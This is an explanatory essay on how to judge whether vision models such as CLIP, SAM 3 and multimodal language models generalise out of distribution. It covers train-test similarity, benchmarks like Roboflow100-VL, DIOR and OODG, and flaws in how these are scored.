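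A detector may have trained on a copy of a test image, in which case its score on that image is weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. If it has instead trained on similar images, such as other sketches of dogs, it still has to find a dog it has never seen, but in a familiar style. It has to generalise to an unfamiliar style only if it has trained on neither copies nor similar images.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these cases for CLIP, which classifies a picture by choosing the class name that matches it best. They used a version trained on LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web images. Their test sets included ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contain drawings and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. Researchers call these sets OOD because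 they differ from ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP didn't learn from ImageNet.

LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of only 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's own training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate and 35% of those with no similar counterpart. Even if removing the duplicates lowered accuracy on those sketches from 69% to 35%, overall accuracy would drop by only about one point (3.1% of 34 points).

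Similar images could matter much more. To measure similarity, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a CLIP model to turn each image into a list of numbers and computed the cosine similarity of two such lists *a* and *b*:

*s*(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The similarity score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower if they don't. CLIP's accuracy rose steadily with a test image's similarity to its nearest training image. That alone doesn't show that similar training images help, because a typical drawing of a common object has more similar images on the web and is probably also easier to recognise.

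They therefore retrained after removing images from a 199-million-image version of LAION that had no redundant images. They removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, either those most similar to the test set or a random selection. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the most similar images, so these images do help. When they removed the least similar images first, they could discard about half of the dataset without lowering accuracy on the test set. Much of a web-scale dataset may therefore contribute little to any one benchmark.

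### Retraining without the similar images

Removing 50 million images takes away much more than close neighbours of the test sketches. The main experiment was more precise.

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and note the similarity.
2. Remove every web image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on the remaining images and test it.

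Suppose a test sketch has a similarity of 0.55 to its nearest ImageNet image, and the web data contain images with similarities of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.50 to it. The first two are removed because their similarity is above 0.55, and the third is kept. After this filtering, the test sketches are about as far from the web data as from ImageNet. If close neighbours were the main reason for CLIP's success on sketches, a model trained on the filtered data should do much worse on them.

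Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP did only slightly worse on test sets when similar images were removed from its training data, though the drop was larger on some sets than on others. They conclude that high similarity between training and test images isn't enough to explain CLIP's performance, and that other properties of the training data must matter.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, but the procedure doesn't remove all sketches from the training data. A drawing of a teapot can stay if it isn't very similar to any of the test sketches, and the model can still learn from it how line drawings represent objects. So the experiment shows that CLIP can handle sketches that have no close neighbours in its training data, but not that it could handle them if it had never trained on a drawing.

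The results also concern classifiers. Mao and colleagues did not run a comparable test on the detectors that lead COCO-O, so we don't know how much of EVA's score, for example, depends on training images that resemble the test images. Such a test would be harder to design for a detector. Two street scenes can contain the same drawn dog and still have low overall similarity, so researchers would have to compare individual objects as well as whole images. The test would also require a lot of computation. Each of the CLIP runs took several days on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors, even though the model was fairly small.

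The food-and-drink experiment with SAM 3 doesn't fill this gap. SAM 3's developers describe removing food and drink pictures from the training data for SAM 3 and for the models that checked its labels, but they don't describe removing them from the earlier pre-training of SAM 3's backbone. The experiment also tested new subject matter rather than a new style.

### When coverage is enough

Someone who only wants to use a detector may not care why it works. Suppose a company wants to find objects in pictures that people post online, which include photographs, cartoons and sketches in roughly the same mixture as a web-trained detector's training data. A high COCO-O score is then a good sign for the company, even if the detector scored well only because it was trained on thousands of cartoons.

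Copies remain a problem even for this user, because tomorrow's uploads won't be in the training data. If a tenth of the test images are copies, and a model is 90% accurate on those and 60% accurate on the rest, its benchmark score is 63%, but the user gets 60%. Test images that only resemble training images don't inflate the score this way, as long as the user's images resemble training images too.

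A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method helps with unfamiliar images has more reason to check whether the training data include similar images. If the method's developers also added a million drawings to the training data, the drawings alone may explain a higher score on sketches.

The argument also fails for users whose images don't resemble those on the web. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, argue that some data will always remain out of distribution, because people keep them off the internet or create them after a model's training ends. A factory's pictures of defective parts could meet both conditions.

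### Two collections from one platform

Roboflow100-VL is a benchmark of 100 small detection datasets, with 564 classes and 164,149 images in total. The datasets cover areas including aerial images, documents, industry, medicine and sport. Robicheaux and colleagues took them from Roboflow Universe, a platform where people share datasets made for their own projects. An older benchmark, ODinW13, draws its 13 datasets from the same platform but has mostly common classes. The two are useful to compare because both consist of images that people collected for practical tasks.

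Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on both, first zero-shot, using the datasets' own class names as prompts, and again after fine-tuning on ten labelled objects per class. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, received the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them. The table gives average mAP.

| Model | ODinW13, zero-shot | ODinW13, ten examples | Roboflow100-VL, zero-shot | Roboflow100-VL, ten examples |
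|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 15.2 | 36.5 |
| Grounding DINO (small version) | 49.7 | – | 15.7 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | – | 11.6 | 9.8 |

SAM 3 beats Grounding DINO by 11 points on ODinW13 but trails it by half a point on Roboflow100-VL. Its large advantage on common concepts did not extend to zero-shot detection of specialised ones. The two models differ in design as well as training data, so this isn't a controlled test of coverage. On some of Roboflow100-VL's medical datasets, Robicheaux and colleagues report zero-shot scores below 2% for both Grounding DINO and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

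Robicheaux and colleagues chose these datasets to be difficult, which partly explains low zero-shot scores. They removed datasets with common classes and looked for ambiguous names, such as "button", which can mean part of a shirt or part of a machine. They say they designed the benchmark so that prompting a model with class names wouldn't be enough to solve it. We therefore can't infer from a score of 15 how a detector would do on a randomly chosen specialist's dataset.

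The class names show why, since some are acronyms such as "DIP" and "MCP", which doctors use for finger joints. In a volleyball dataset, the detector has to tell a "block" from a "set", two moves in the game. It might outline both players perfectly and still score near zero because it can't match the moves to their names. This is closer to the pangolin than to the dog in the snowstorm, because the problem is an unfamiliar concept rather than unfamiliar conditions. In other datasets, which contain X-rays or thermal images, the difficulty may come from the type of image.

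Fine-tuning on ten examples per class raises SAM 3's score by 21 points. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a detector to process a new kind of image, so its backbone must already produce useful features for many of these datasets. This suggests class names account for a good part of the zero-shot failure. But the examples also show the detector what the objects look like and how the annotators drew the boxes, so names can't explain the whole gain. Some of the remaining gap may come from the difficulty of the images, many of which contain more than 100 objects.

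Robicheaux and colleagues also gave the models instructions like those written for human annotators, with descriptions and a few pictures for each class. Qwen2.5-VL improved, but Gemini 2.5 Pro became considerably worse. The instructions should have helped a lot if unfamiliar names were the only obstacle. However, Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that these models learned to detect objects from rigidly formatted prompts and can't make good use of longer explanations, so the result doesn't rule out names as the main obstacle.

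### Airports from above

Aerial images are useful for studying the role of class names, because most of the classes have ordinary names but look unusual. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3 on DIOR, a dataset of satellite and aerial images with 20 classes such as ships, bridges and airports. With only the class names as prompts, SAM 3 scored 11.7 mAP, which was still better than the other zero-shot detectors they tried: OWLv2 (9.4), Grounding DINO (2.3) and YOLO-World (1.2).

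They then replaced the name with one of the true boxes for that class in the same image, chosen at random, and asked SAM 3 to find all objects of that kind. Its score rose to 67.4. Dabaja and Celik conclude that the bottleneck is text rather than SAM 3's ability to locate objects. They suggest that it learned words such as "church" mostly from pictures taken at ground level, which show a church's steeple, though they didn't examine the model's internal features to check.

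The comparison exaggerates the role of names, for a reason they partly acknowledge. The score counts the object whose box the model was given in its prompt. An aerial image usually contains only one airport, so a model that returned the box from its prompt would get nearly full marks for airports. If every image contained ten ships, returning that box would find a tenth of them, for an average precision of about 11. The score for a class that usually appears once per image is therefore very weak evidence of how well the model detects that class.

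The table separates some classes that usually appear alone from some that tend to appear in groups. For both columns, Dabaja and Celik counted only the classes present in each image, so the columns are comparable.

| Class | Class name only | One true box |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.0 | 92.4 |
| Train station | 0.6 | 84.3 |
| Airplane | 62.4 | 66.5 |
| Ship | 14.5 | 50.3 |
| Storage tank | 25.9 | 49.2 |
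| Vehicle | 21.5 | 33.9 |
| All 20 classes | 13.1 | 67.4 |

For the four classes that come in groups, the mean rises from 31 to 50, a large gain but much smaller than the rise from 13 to 67 over all classes. A true box also helps when the names are familiar. In Carion and colleagues' tests, it raised SAM 3's score from 58.8 to 76.8 on COCO and from 63.1 to 82.2 on ODinW13, again counting only classes that were present. So a gain of 18 or 19 points is normal for SAM 3, even on everyday objects. Dabaja and Celik found a similar gain on iSAID, a second aerial dataset with much more crowded images. SAM 3 had to outline objects there instead of boxing them, and its score rose by 20 points.

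Class names cause some of the failures. When Dabaja and Celik gave SAM 3 the name "baseball field" as well as the box, its score for that class fell from 78.3 to 63.1. Perhaps SAM 3 includes more or less of the ground in the field than DIOR's annotators did. For harbours, adding the name raised the score by 5.6 points.

Other failures seem to come from the images. SAM 3 scored only 30.9 on windmills even with a true box, and with both kinds of prompt it did far better on large windmills (74.8) than on small ones (14.7). But SAM 3 found airplanes well from the name alone, so the view from above can't be the whole explanation. Airplanes may be easier because their outline is distinctive from any angle, or because the web has many pictures of them from above.

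Models can certainly learn something about aerial images from web data. On a set of 10,000 aerial images showing 30 kinds of scene, the largest CLIP model in the comparison classified 69% correctly without any fine-tuning on aerial images. SAM 3 classified 39% correctly and got every school and viaduct wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SAM 3 was trained to find objects that match short phrases, not to describe whole scenes. Still, the results show that aerial images can't be assumed to be OOD for every web-trained model.

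A cleaner experiment would take the example box from a different aerial image. The model would still learn what a harbour looks like from above, but it couldn't score by returning the box it was given. SAM 3 only accepts examples from the image it is working on, so the experiment would need a different detector. Trying several names for each class on the same images would also help, since a large improvement from a name like "sports ground seen from above" would have to come from the wording.

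### Defining the shift inside the prompt

Multimodal language models can also locate objects, by writing the coordinates of a box as text. Li and colleagues test them in OODG, the second benchmark built on COUNTS, where the shift is between the examples in the prompt and the test image. The experimenter controls this shift completely. The set-up also resembles how people use these models, since users often supply a few worked examples but can't change what the model has already learned.

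The table gives accuracy in each of the benchmark's five settings, averaged over six domains. The task is to choose a marked object's name from four options.

| Setting | Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | 70.1% | 57.0% |
| Matched | Two from the same distribution as the test image | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Covariate shift | Two from a different domain | 60.4% | 32.8% |
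| Label shift | Two with a different distribution of labels | 59.5% | 28.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Four in which an irrelevant feature goes with the answer | 56.7% | 60.8% |

In the last setting, the irrelevant feature might be poor light, if every cat in the prompt is in a dim room.

Gemini gains 16 points with matched examples and loses 24 with examples from another domain. GPT-4o changes much less in either direction. Li and colleagues infer that Gemini extracts more from its examples, which helps when they are representative and hurts when they aren't. With four or eight mismatched examples, Gemini did about as badly as with two.

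With two examples from another domain, Gemini was right only about 12% of the time on the sky, occlusion and grass images, but about 50% of the time on the other three domains. A model that couldn't recognise the objects should still get about 25% by guessing, so the lower score suggests something other than poor generalisation. Gemini may have repeated the answer from an example, either the letter or the object's name, which would be a failure to follow the task rather than to recognise the objects. Shuffling the order of the options and counting how often the model's answer matches the examples would test this.

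OODG therefore measures how well a model handles misleading examples, not unfamiliar images. A user with images from an unusual setting and no matching examples could give Gemini no examples at all and get its zero-shot score of 57%.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Many of the detailed scores are multiples of one seventh or one ninth (such as 0.143 and 0.222), which suggests that each combination of domain and object size had only seven or nine test questions. With seven questions, one answer changes the score by 14 points. The overall figures combine 18 of these groups, or perhaps 150 questions, so their margin of error is about 8 points either way. Gemini's drop is much too large to be noise, but the 7-point difference between GPT-4o's scores with matched and mismatched examples could be.

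The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 "only achieve 56.7% and 28.0% accuracy". These figures match each model's lowest overall score and come from different settings. GPT-4o scores 70.1% without any examples; the main text, which leaves out the grass domain, gives 65.9%. A reader of the abstract could easily mistake 56.7% for GPT-4o's normal performance.

Even the 56.7% is doubtful, because the 18 detailed scores behind it are identical to those listed for GPT-4-turbo with no examples. Claude 3 Opus also has 16 of these 18 scores in the spurious-correlation setting. Somebody probably copied a row by mistake. The error matters little for the abstract, since GPT-4o's next lowest score is 58.0%, but the results for spurious correlations are hard to rely on.

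#### Writing boxes as text

OODG also tests whether the models can find objects and return their coordinates. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 10.6 mAP and Gemini-1.5-Flash scored 8.2. With two examples from another domain, GPT-4o fell to 2.3 and Gemini to exactly zero for every domain and object size. These zeros may mean that Gemini copied the coordinates in the examples or used the wrong format.

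mAP also puts language models at a disadvantage, because it depends on ranking boxes by confidence and these models usually don't give a confidence for each box. OODG's prompt doesn't ask for one. Suppose a test set has 100 dogs, and a model returns 80 correct boxes and 80 wrong ones. If it ranks all the correct boxes first, its average precision is about 80. If the order is random, precision is about 0.50 throughout and the average precision is about 40, for exactly the same boxes. Robicheaux and colleagues suggest this as one reason why specialised detectors consistently beat multimodal language models on Roboflow100-VL, along with the fact that nothing stops the language models from returning overlapping boxes.

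Scores also depend on which classes the prompt names. Robicheaux and colleagues found that the published ODinW results for Qwen2.5-VL came from prompts that named only the classes present in each image. An ordinary detection test names every class, so the model can report objects that aren't there. They report that leaving out the absent classes greatly reduces these false positives, so scores from the two methods shouldn't be ranked together.

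All the language models in OODG date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may well locate objects better, so these scores are a poor guide to current ones. However, a result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, suggests that examples can still lower a newer model's score. On Roboflow100-VL, ten examples of the right classes lowered its score from 11.6 to 9.8, while fine-tuning on ten examples more than doubled the scores of SAM 3 and Grounding DINO.

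### Objects that captions leave out

Another approach is to identify the objects a model probably learned poorly, even if its training data included similar images. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on images with text mostly learn about the main subject of each picture, since a caption might read "a couple having lunch" without mentioning the bench behind them. They therefore count an object as OOD if it is a minor part of the scene and unrelated to the main subject, or if it has an unusual form.

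To find such objects automatically, they use models like CLIP to estimate how strongly an image supports a description, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). Zlotnikov and colleagues used a normalised form of PMI for objects and scenes. If "bench" fits 1% of pictures in general but a model gives it a probability of only 0.2% for this picture, the PMI is log(0.2% / 1%), or about −1.6. The negative value means that the model gives a bench a lower probability for this picture than for pictures in general, even though the picture contains one.

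Lin and colleagues run several such models on images whose contents are known. Objects that all the models treat as poorly supported go into a hard set, and objects on which the models disagree go into a simpler one. After people check the sets, there are about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 18,000 of them hard. Further questions test whether the models can count objects and reason about them. Lin and colleagues tested ten recent models and report that both open and closed models did notably worse on these items than on ordinary ones, even though the classes are common.

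The benchmark is a useful collection of objects that models overlook, but calling them OOD is debatable. A small bench at the edge of a holiday photograph, like the small plane in an ordinary sky, may just be a hard example of something common. Lin and colleagues say their images overlap very little with the training data of open models, but a new photograph of a common scene isn't a distribution shift.

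The selection itself also makes some loss of accuracy likely. The items are objects that CLIP-like models failed to recognise, and many multimodal language models use a similar model to process images, so they will tend to fail on the same objects. A comparison with objects of the same size and visibility that the CLIP-like models did recognise would remove part of this effect.

Researchers could also test this explanation directly by adding captions that mention minor objects to the training data, retraining a model, and asking it about the bench again. If the model now found the bench, the original training had covered the picture but not the object. If it still missed the bench, that was more likely because the bench is small and hard to see.
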